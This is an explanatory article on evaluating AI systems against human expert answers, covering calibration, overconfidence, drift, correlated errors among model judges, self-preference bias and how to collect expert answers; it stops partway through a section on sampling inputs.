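# Using human expert answers to detect drift and overconfidence in AI outputs

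## What a parallel human answer can show

Expert comparison evaluates an AI system by having qualified people work through the same inputs and comparing their answers with the system's. The practice is most developed in medicine, but it suits any field where correct answers arrive late, are expensive to establish or never become available. Evaluators use it to find out whether a system's stated confidence exceeds its accuracy, whether its behaviour has changed, and where it departs from professional judgement. These questions need different data, and a single figure for "agreement with experts" does not answer any of them.

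### Two readings of one file

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) compared two OpenAI language models, o1 and GPT-4o, with two board-certified internists. They drew 80 emergency patients at random from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and retrieved the records of 79. They used each patient's record as it stood at three points: triage, the emergency physician's evaluation, and admission to a ward or intensive care. The models and the internists received the same text, and each wrote a ranked list of possible diagnoses from that text alone.

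Two other physicians read every full chart, including follow-up visits, and recorded the final diagnosis. They then scored all the lists without knowing who or what had written them. To hide authorship, the team expanded abbreviations and cut each list to five diagnoses. When asked to guess the source, the graders answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time. At triage, o1's list included the right diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the two doctors. By admission the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 79.7% and the doctors at 75.9% and 68.4%.

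Those scores are for 2024 models, but the study's design remains useful because it keeps the model's answers, the doctors' answers and the final diagnosis separate. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) noted that the doctors and models worked from text only, whereas clinicians normally also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. The internists' lists therefore measure how well doctors diagnose from a written record, and they may do better when they can see the patient.

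An internist's list in this study is an *expert reference answer*, meaning an answer or rating by a qualified person or panel that an evaluator compares with a model's output on the same input. A reference answer may be wrong, and the internists' lists at triage in Boston were wrong about half the time. The study used *parallel assessment*, in which experts and the model handle the same inputs independently and neither sees the other's answer. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) describes another example, in which six physicians assessed each of 60 real outpatient cases without seeing the models' output or each other's answers.

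Outside medicine, OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) has industry professionals compare a model's work product with one that a human expert made for the same task, without labels showing which is which. No later outcome shows which was right, so the professionals' preference is the only standard. Hiding authorship was also harder there because Grok's output occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

In live use, a human answer can easily lose its independence from the AI's. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with Google's diagnostic system AMIE before an urgent care visit. The doctors received the transcript, with AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, before they saw the patient. That may well help the doctor, but the doctor's diagnosis is then no longer a parallel answer. The researchers took the final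 diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later. Much larger datasets have the same problem. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* discusses 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They had access to the list when they chose, so the figure measures agreement with the AI, not accuracy.

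Hospitals can avoid this through *silent deployment*. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines it as running the tool in the background on live cases while staff log its outputs and withhold them from anyone making decisions. A silent run still needs a standard to compare the outputs against. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 such evaluations, nearly all of which reported technical performance metrics. Far fewer reported checking the outputs against what clinicians on site established about the patient.

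### Calibration, overconfidence, divergence and drift

Calibration has two meanings in this field, and writers switch between them without saying so. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gives the usual definition of the first, which is that predictions made with probability *p* should be correct about *p* of the time. If a model states 90% confidence in each of a hundred answers, about ninety of them should be right.

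*Overconfidence* means that average stated confidence is higher than the share of right answers. Language models tend to be overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected models' confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, which should add up to 100%. The totals averaged roughly 198% to 315% when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own, and roughly 135% to 243% when it presented the answer as the user's. This check exposes overconfidence without an expert answer or a known outcome, but it cannot show how far confidence exceeds accuracy.

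The second meaning concerns an *automated judge*, a language model that scores a model's outputs. Developers use such judges because human grading is slow and expensive. "Calibrating a judge" means correcting its scores with human labels. Judges need this correction. *The RAT* (2026) reports two judges that accepted most good results but also a substantial share of bad ones, which inflated the tested system's success rate. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), a judge built on the model Qwen2.5 consistently scored conversations lower than people did.

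A single formula can combine the two meanings of calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) measures a judge's calibration error by comparing its confidence with how often it agrees with humans, whereas the first meaning would require comparing its confidence with how often it is right. The measure is usable, but a judge that does well on it is calibrated to its human raters, including their mistakes.

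*Divergence* is a gap between model and expert answers at one point in time. *Drift* is a change over time in how a model, an automated judge or a group of human raters responds to comparable material. For example, a panel of human raters that grades leniently in spring may grade harshly by autumn.

### Model with expert, model with itself, model with the truth

Comparing a model's answers with an expert's shows how much they differ and on which cases. Whether a gap is large depends on how often experts differ from one another, so the better studies measure that too. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) does so for automated judges. On one set of emergency-room cases, physicians' scores agreed with each other 88% of the time, and the best judge, Claude, agreed with physicians 91% of the time. But a judge's agreement with physicians on one task may not carry over to another.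 On a set of classic diagnostic vignettes, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time, and GPT-5's scores averaged 15 points below theirs.

Comparing the model's answers with the experts' gives only indirect evidence of overconfidence and drift. The model's confidence minus its rate of agreement with the experts gives a rough estimate of overconfidence, but the estimate can be several points too high or too low. If agreement falls from one quarter to the next, the cause may be a change in the model, the expert panel, or the mix of cases.

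Running a model again on inputs it has already answered can reveal drift, but not overconfidence or divergence, because a model can be consistently wrong. The comparison also has to allow for ordinary variation between runs. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, ran a product called Doctorina twice on 150 simulated Polish-language consultations. This is the developer's own study, so its comparisons with rivals call for caution. The top diagnosis matched the reference in 82% of cases on one run and about 81% on the other, but 22 of the 150 cases changed from a match to a miss or the reverse. Technical failures explain only part of that, because 17 cases changed among the 143 where both runs produced a valid diagnosis. A later run that differed from the first on 15% of cases would therefore not be evidence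 of drift in this product.

Measuring overconfidence in the strict sense requires knowing the correct answers, because its definition includes the share of answers that are right. Outcomes collected over time can also show drift in accuracy. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports on a model that predicted length of stay for each of 1,052 admissions to Great Ormond Street Hospital in London over six months. The hospital stored the predictions out of clinicians' sight, and the researchers compared them with actual stays month by month.

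A parallel human answer can show how a competent professional would have done on the same case, which outcomes alone cannot. In the Doctorina study, all five AI systems missed the reference diagnosis in eight cases. In seven of those, every physician who took the case missed it as well. Scoring against the reference diagnosis alone would count all eight as AI failures, but the physicians' answers suggest that those seven cases were hard for everyone or that their reference diagnoses should be rechecked.

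Mistaking agreement with experts for accuracy can have large consequences. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation at the root tip of a tooth. In 34 of them, the AI was scored against a human reading of the same image it had analysed, or the reviewers could not establish what it was scored against. One commercial product family found 92.3% of the lesions that human readers had marked on the same images, but 47.9% of the lesions visible on a separate three-dimensional scan that was read blind, and either figure could be advertised as its "sensitivity".

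### A hundred cases

Suppose a model and an expert each answer 100 cases whose outcomes later become known. The model is right on 80, the expert on 85, and both on 70. Both are wrong on 5, and on 3 of those they give the same wrong answer.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Model wrong** | 15 | 5 (3 with the same wrong answer) | 20 |
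| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Before the outcomes are known, an evaluator can see only that the model and the expert agree on 73 cases and disagree on 27. Both are right in 70 of the 73 and both are wrong in 3, but the evaluator can't tell which are which from the answers alone. Of the 27 disagreements, the model is right in 10, the expert in 15 and neither in 2. An evaluator who counts every disagreement as a model failure therefore marks 10 correct answers as wrong.

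Knowing the expert's overall accuracy narrows the model's possible accuracy only to a wide range. If the two agree on 73 of 100 cases and the expert is right on 85, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 58% to 88%. It would be 58% if the model had repeated all 15 of the expert's errors, and 88% if it had answered all 15 of those cases correctly. Finding the true figure, 80%, requires checking the model's answers against the outcomes.

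Now suppose that the model's average stated confidence is 92%. It is overconfident by 12 points when scored against the truth (92 minus 80), but appears overconfident by 19 when scored against the expert (92 minus 73). The extra 7 points are the 10 correct answers marked wrong because the expert was mistaken, less the 3 wrong answers marked right because the expert made the same mistake. If identical errors outnumber the cases that only the model gets right, scoring against the expert instead understates the overconfidence. This is more likely when the two have correlated errors, meaning mistakes that fall on the same items more often than independence would predict.

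Real shared errors can be much more common than 3 in 73. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an assistant built on GPT-4o that ran unseen behind 120 consultations with simulated patients, chosen to be difficult. Doctor and assistant agreed in 66 consultations (55%). They were both right in 47 of these and made the same error in the other 19, so 29% of their agreements were on a wrong diagnosis. The agreement rate was within six points of the assistant's accuracy (73 consultations, or 61%), largely because the 19 shared errors offset most of the 26 cases in which the assistant was right and the doctor's first diagnosis did not match.

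Without the hidden condition, the same experiment would have had no way to separate copying from coincidence. When the assistant was wrong but doctors could not see its suggestion, they made the same error in 19 of 47 consultations. When they could see it, they did so in 29 of 51. The researchers call the hidden figure "error concordance", because doctors could not have copied a suggestion they never saw, and treat only the visible figure as possible adoption. The difference between the two rates was not statistically conclusive.

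### The expert as a measuring instrument

An expert reference answer is best treated as a reading from an instrument with its own error. Metrology, the science of measurement, has long treated its measurement standards this way. The field's standard vocabulary (JCGM, 2012) defines calibration as relating an instrument's indications to the values of a measurement standard, with an uncertainty attached to both. It adds that where one calibration depends on another, uncertainty "necessarily increases" along the sequence.

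The dental studies contain such a sequence, with tissue under the microscope as the reference. Alkhattab and Bokhary report that in jaws from human cadavers, the three-dimensional scan detected 89% of the lesions that tissue confirmed, while a single digital radiograph detected 27%. Human reading adds another step, and two specialists who read 1,717 radiographs blind disagreed on 22% of teeth. A model's agreement with readers of such images is therefore limited both by what the images miss and by what is lost in reading them. Adding more radiographs would make the agreement figure more precise but would not recover lesions that the radiographs fail to show.

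## Why a model's check of its own answers is weak evidence

Checking answers with a language model is faster and cheaper than collecting expert answers, but a checker that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks will mark those mistakes as correct. *Circular validation* means checking a model's outputs with the same model, or with one that shares its errors. Agreement in such a check is weak evidence that the outputs are correct.

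A model that grades its own answer can repeat the error it is meant to catch. Suppose its training text contained an outdated dose for a drug. The model recommends that dose, and when a second prompt asks whether the recommendation is correct, it draws on the same text and says yes. A related model, such as a newer version from the same company, may well have learned the same dose. Taking a majority vote among several models can correct a mistake that only one of them makes, but it will confirm a mistake that most of them share.

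### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

Suppose two checkers judge each claim in a set separately, and all the claims are false. The first checker wrongly accepts a share *p₁* of the claims, and the second wrongly accepts a share *p₂*. For each claim, *E₁* is 1 if the first checker accepts it and 0 otherwise, and *E₂* is defined the same way for the second. The product *E₁E₂* is 1 only when both accept, so its average is the share of claims that both wrongly accept.

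The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here that gives:

Cov(*E₁*, *E₂*) = P(both accept) − *p₁p₂*

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a quantity that equals 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1−*p*)). Substituting and rearranging gives the shared-error formula:

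P(both accept) = *p₁p₂* + ρ·√(*p₁*(1−*p₁*))·√(*p₂*(1−*p₂*))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If both error rates are 10%, the first term is 1% and the second is 9% times ρ.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | False claims that both accept | Share of the first checker's errors that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
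| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Both checkers are equally accurate in every row. An evaluator who knows their accuracy and assumes their errors are independent would expect 10 of every 1,000 false claims to get past both, but 37 do when the correlation is 0.3.

The share of false claims that two checkers both accept cannexceed the lower of their two error rates. If one checker accepts only 2% of false claims, at most 2% will get past both, however similar their errors are. A second checker can therefore help by being more accurate or by making different errors, and evaluators who pick a checker from another company tend to rely on it making different errors.

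Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much that choice helps. They ran 15 open-weight models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of fixed claims, ranging from simple facts and common misconceptions to the sentiment of film reviews. Pairing the models gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. They read each model's verdict from its probability of answering "Yes", and with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to separate true from false claims using the model's internal activations.

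With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The formula shows why the gain is small. If each model has an error rate of 10%, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate at which both err from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%.

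Accuracy also explains why probes did better than the models' own answers. When the researchers matched how often each method accepted a claim, the shared rate was 9.1% for probes and 13.3% for the models' own answers, even though the probes' errors were at least as correlated. The shared rate varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%, than between families. Knowing who made a model therefore does little to predict how well it will check another particular model, and an evaluator has to measure that on labelled cases. The study may also overstate how well model checks work, because its models judged fixed claims. Errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written.

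### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the public leaderboard Helm. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

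The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others, as an evaluator without labels might. This judge inflated the scores of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider, and lowered the scores of stronger models. Like agreement with an expert in the hundred-case example, this scoring credits shared mistakes and penalises right answers that the judge missed. A weak model shares many of the judge's errors and is rarely right where the judge is wrong, so its score rises, while a strong model's score falls. The judge would score 100% against its own key, so this method can't show that a new model has overtaken it. Kim and colleagues advise using questions with known answers to measure the distortion for each pairing of judge and model.

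Models that grade free-text answers show a similar bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested nine judge models, which marked written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Barring a judge from grading its own outputs is therefore not enough to remove this bias, though the correlation does not establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

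To measure resemblance, Goel and colleagues had to allow for the fact that two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement comes from the probabilities the two models assign to each option, so two different wrong answers count as disagreement. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

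AI judges from autumn 2026 still share errors, even when their designs differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, against three conventional judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The test material had already been graded by people and included learners' essays and chatbot replies. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the conventional judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

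Some of those "errors" are debatable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on material that several people had graded, 62 were on items where the graders disagreed with each other. The judges may also have lacked grading conventions that the human graders knew. Even so, when Jev confidently departed from the human grade, the conventional judges nearly always gave the same answer as Jev, so checking Jev's answers with them would rarely have revealed the difference.

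### Panels of models

Adding judges helps less than one would expect from their number. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three datasets, using 1,000 items from each. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and in AlphaNLI they judged which of two explanations is likelier. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as the correct answer.

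Kohli borrowed a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that a correlated panel is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. On MNLI φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/φ, about 2.6, so even a hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

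| Dataset | Effective votes, nine models | Effective votes, human annotators | Panel's accuracy | Best single model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 5.8 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 4.8 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 4.0 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The human figures show that people share errors too, though less than the models do. Better weighting of the models' votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when the weighting method had access to the correct answers. Panels do have an advantage over a judge picked at random, which matters because nobody can identify the best judge without labels. On MNLI, the average judge was right about 67.5% of the time, and the panel scored more than four points higher.

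Unanimous agreement among models is weaker evidence than it seems. On MNLI, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them. They were right on 90.9% of these items, whereas nine independent judges of that accuracy would have been right on 99.99%.

Knowing how often each pair of checkers fails together is not enough to determine how often a whole panel will fail. Suppose three checkers each accept 100 of 1,000 false claims, and any two of them accept 37 of the same claims, as in the table for ρ = 0.3. The number that all three accept could be anything from 0 to 37. If it is 0, requiring all three to accept a claim would remove every false one. If it is 37, the third checker adds nothing to the first two.

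In practice, models all fail on the same problem more often than the correlations between pairs of models predict. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small count, so the uncertainty range is wide (3.0% to 8.1%), but even the low end is above the prediction. A vote among models cannot produce the right answer to a problem they all got wrong, though if their wrong answers differ, the evaluator can at least see that they disagree.

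### Do models favour their own answers?

*Self-preference* means that a model acting as judge rates its own outputs above equally good ones from other models. If this effect is real, self-grading is biased in addition to having the shared errors.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested for self-preference on criteria that should not depend on taste. Twelve models judged whether outputs met criteria that a program could check, such as containing no commas or passing a given code test. When an output failed a criterion, the researchers checked whether the judge wrongly passed it. They then compared how often each judge made this error on its own outputs and on those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no self-preference.

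On the coding tests, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, about 6 for its open-weight relative GPT-oss-120B, and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several judges had ratios near or below 1. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts right, so its high ratio may compare two low error rates. On the simpler instructions, nearly every judge had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two.

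The bias can still change a ranking. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed grading criteria, the smallest Gemma model scored itself nearly 11 points higher than the reference did, after an adjustment for its general leniency. GPT-5 scored itself 4 to 5 points higher. The reference in this part of the study was the majority vote of five models, so these gaps measure disagreement with other models, not with doctors. In a separate test on the simpler instructions, replacing a single judge with a committee reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

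A simpler explanation for much of this is that a judge that could not answer a question will struggle to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and will sometimes choose its own wrong answer because it is guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this on 37,448 comparisons, rerunning four earlier studies of self-preference. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and measured how strongly the judge favoured it over a better answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a different model and measured again. Any preference that remains in the second test cannot be self-preference, because neither answer is the judge's own.

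On average, this kind of uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On the general-knowledge exam MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% of being the better answer, but subtracting the control removed all but 0.3 points of that. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% and other models' wrong answers about 43%, which leaves 19 points of real self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues still find the bias, most consistently in the larger Qwen models.

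Pombal and colleagues answer part of this objection. They grouped the coding problems by how hard all twelve judges found them to grade, then recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every group where it had failures to judge. GPT-oss-120B's fell to about 1 in the hardest group, so difficulty probably explains some of its apparent bias. Unlike Roytburg and colleagues' control, this one does not match wrong answers to the same question, so the two studies leave the size of the effect open, though self-preference looks real for some models and negligible for others.

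An evaluator who wants to know whether an answer is right may find the 43% more worrying than the 19 points. Switching to a different judge removes self-preference in the narrow sense, but it does not help if the new judge cannot answer the question either.

### Where model checks do work

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce, such as the factors of a large number, which can be checked by multiplying them together. In the shared-error formula, an easy check lowers the checker's error rate, which limits how many mistakes can get past both the model and the checker, however correlated their errors are. Goel and colleagues caution that a judge's preference for a familiar style could still influence its marks on such tasks.

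The safest checks do not depend on a language model's opinion. In the coding part of Pombal and colleagues' study, running the tests showed whether the code passed, while the judges made errors because they predicted the result instead. Proof assistants such as Lean similarly check each step of a formal mathematical proof. Someone still has to confirm that the tests cover what the code is supposed to do and that the formal statement matches the original question.

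Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, made the strongest case for model checks on questions without such a procedure. They collected 500 unanswered questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and designed "validators" to screen models' attempts at them. Because those questions have no known answers, the researchers first tested the validators on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions with known answers. OpenAI's o3 answered only 20% of a sample correctly, but it judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time.

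The main validator works in three stages. The checking model first infers a question from the answer and compares it with the real question. It then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each stage repeats its check and rejects the answer unless every verdict is favourable. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the checker, 73.2% of verdicts were correct, compared with 21.6% using a simple prompt. The validator also largely removed o3's tendency to overrate models from its own company.

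Those accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because the study's results imply that only about 65 of the 500 test answers were right. A validator that rejected everything would have scored 87%, slightly better than the best real one (85.4%). A more useful measure is the share of passed answers that were right. With the simple Claude prompt, that share was 13.3%, almost exactly the share of right answers in the whole set, so a pass gave the evaluator practically no information. The best validator, which required two models to agree, reached 40% (16 of the 40 answers it passed), but it rejected the other 49 right answers.

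Filtering answers this way saves a human reviewer work, since two in five of the answers they check are right instead of one in eight, but it does not replace the reviewer. On the unsolved questions, 144 answers passed the main validator. People were able to check 91 of them and confirmed 10. A common fault was citing a publication that does not exist. The validators were also unreliable for ranking models, since four of the five answering models came first under at least one validator. Newer models may well do better than these 2025 ones, but people would again have to check the answers that passed to find out.

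Contradictions can also reveal errors without an outside answer. If a model accepts both that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72, it must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues extend this idea to two models with what they call the *consistency floor*. They pair each claim with an opposite so that exactly one of the two is true, then count the pairs in which both models accept both claims. Each of these pairs contains a false claim that both models accepted, so the count is a minimum for their shared errors.

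In one example, two models judge 100 pairs of arithmetic claims, each with one true claim and one false claim. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. Because the two claims in a pair can't both be true, even someone who knows no arithmetic can tell that both models accept a false claim in at least 6% of pairs. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, an error called a *shared flip*. Their verdicts are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth. No analysis of the verdicts can distinguish the two cases, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" on such a pair would leave every verdict unchanged.

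On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the floor was only 2% to 11%. The floor also becomes less informative as models become more consistent, because a model that never contradicts itself has a floor of zero however often it is wrong. The model with the outdated dose would pass this test if it also rejected the current dose. The guarantee also fails if a faulty pair contains two true claims.

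The internal probes can help somewhat in deciding which claims to send to a person. When the researchers ranked jointly accepted claims by how unsure the less certain probe was, 23% of the most uncertain tenth were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims, which is the rate a reviewer would expect when picking from them at random. However, this ranking requires probes trained on labelled data.

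### How an outside answer breaks the circle

A human expert's errors come partly from different sources than a model's. A doctor has learned from patients and colleagues as well as from text, and may notice what the written record leaves out. Models and experts share some errors, because they have learned from some of the same books and some cases are hard for everyone. But an expert can be a better check on a model's answers than the model itself, even without being more accurate.

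Suppose a model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims. A second model wrongly accepts 5%, but its errors correlate at 0.6 with the first model's. By the shared-error formula, both models accept 4.4% of false claims. If an expert wrongly accepts 10%, with a correlation of 0.1, the expert and the first model both accept 1.9%. The expert wrongly accepts twice as many false claims as the second model but misses less than half as many of the first model's errors.

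Expert answers can also help an evaluator decide how far to trust cheaper checks by models. The evaluator cannot tell from the models' verdicts alone how often the models are wrong or how correlated their errors are. With sound expert answers for a sample of cases, the evaluator can estimate both and statistically correct a model judge's scores.

All of this depends on the expert not having used the model. If the expert copies the model's verdict on 30% of cases and works alone on the rest, where each independently accepts 10% of false claims, then both accept 10% of the false claims in the copied cases and 1% in the others. Overall, they both accept 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%, or 3.7%, of false claims, the same as if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. An expert who copies every verdict raises the correlation to 1 and catches none of the model's errors.

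The expert's own error rate stays at 10%, so tracking the expert's accuracy would not reveal the copying. The only visible change is that the expert agrees with the model more often, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a good sign. If several experts consult the same assistant, they will also agree with one another more often, and the panel will look more reliable than it is. Consulting an assistant other than the model under test helps only to the extent that the two make different errors.

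An evaluator can also unintentionally compare an AI partly with itself, for example by using the diagnoses from the 102,059 AI-assisted virtual visits as expert answers. Expert answers can serve as an outside check only if the experts worked without AI help, and the evaluator needs a record of how they worked to confirm this.

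## Choosing experts and collecting their answers

An evaluator has to make several decisions before the first expert sees a case, because mistakes at this stage are hard to fix. The evaluator can recalculate a statistic later, but can't make an expert forget a model's answer or recover individual ratings from a stored average.

### Defining the judgement

Experts can either answer the question themselves or rate an answer from the model. Answering takes longer, but it shows what an expert would have said without seeing the model's answer. Rating is quicker and suits open-ended questions with many good answers. But an expert who has read the model's answer can no longer give an independent one on the same case.

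Ratings may also measure something other than what the evaluator wants. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians at an Israeli hospital rated answers to questions from their own practice for qualities such as reliability, relevance and clarity. Their satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature the answers cited. Five physicians is a small group, but an evaluator who cares about citations should still have someone look them up.

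If ratings are the only practical option, including human answers among the AI outputs gives a point of comparison. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient encounters, with a list of diagnoses and orders for each encounter. The list came from one of two models or from the treating clinician's decisions, and the reviewers did not know which. They marked the items they disagreed with and added any that were missing. Their objections to the treating clinicians' decisions gave a baseline for their objections to the models' suggestions.

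The answer format can also affect how a model compares with experts. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a ChatGPT model and two intensive care specialists predicted which patients would lose blood supply to part of the brain after a burst aneurysm. The model gave probabilities, while the specialists chose one of four risk categories. The model was statistically no worse than the specialists in all three phases of the illness, but when the researchers reduced its probabilities to the same four categories, they could no longer show this for the first phase. A model can rank two patients by giving one 31% and the other 34%, while a doctor has to put both in the same category, and this can raise the model's score on a measure based on ranking.

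When a question is vague, experts usually disagree with one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that people agreed less with each other and with language models on less reliable tasks. Low agreement between experts and a model may therefore come from a fault in the question, which a short pilot can help to detect. Before the main test in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists studied definitions and examples of each type of error and practised on five reports, which the researchers then left out of the analysis.

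### Choosing the panel

The panel should depend on the claim the evaluator wants to make. For claims about "human-level" ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. If the claim is about professional work, the panel should consist of people who do that work.

"Expert" covers a wide range of people, so evaluators need to say whom they mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for AI developers' tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, a developer that uses a human baseline should at least state how many people took part and their qualifications, including each expert's field and education or experience. For full credit, it should also describe how it recruited them and disclose likely sources of bias,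 such as drawing every expert from one research group. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues draw repeatedly on a 2025 position paper about human baselines by Wei and colleagues, which is also their source for the complaint that developers claim "above human average" scores without saying who the humans were.

Experts from one department are easy to recruit and tend to agree because they share conventions, but they may also share mistakes. With a panel of mixed seniority, an evaluator can check whether a model's answers differ from those of both senior and junior staff. The three radiologists in the report-checking study had ten, six and three years of experience. But with only one person at each level, an evaluator can't separate the effect of experience from individual habits.

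McCaslin and colleagues warn that small samples give noisy baselines and recommend calculating the required size in advance. Having each expert answer more cases gives a better estimate of those experts' accuracy, but a precise estimate of the profession's average also requires enough experts. Suppose individual experts' accuracy varies around the professional average with a standard deviation of 8 points. With three experts, the estimate of that average has a standard error of at least 8/√3, or 4.6 points, however many cases each expert answers. With twelve experts, the minimum is 2.3 points.

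Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on online platforms, are cheaper and easier to find than experts, but they may be a poor substitute even where the task needs no professional licence. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, researchers recruited 165 American crowdworkers to repeat text-coding tasks from published papers, with 20 texts per task. The crowdworkers consistently agreed with the original human coders less than language models did.

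### Sampling the inputs

In simple random sampling, every case has the same chance of selection, so the sample resembles the system's real workload and its average needs no correction. But the sample will contain few rare cases. If 2% of a clinic's messages describe emergencies, a random sample of 200 will contain about four, too few to judge how the model handles them.

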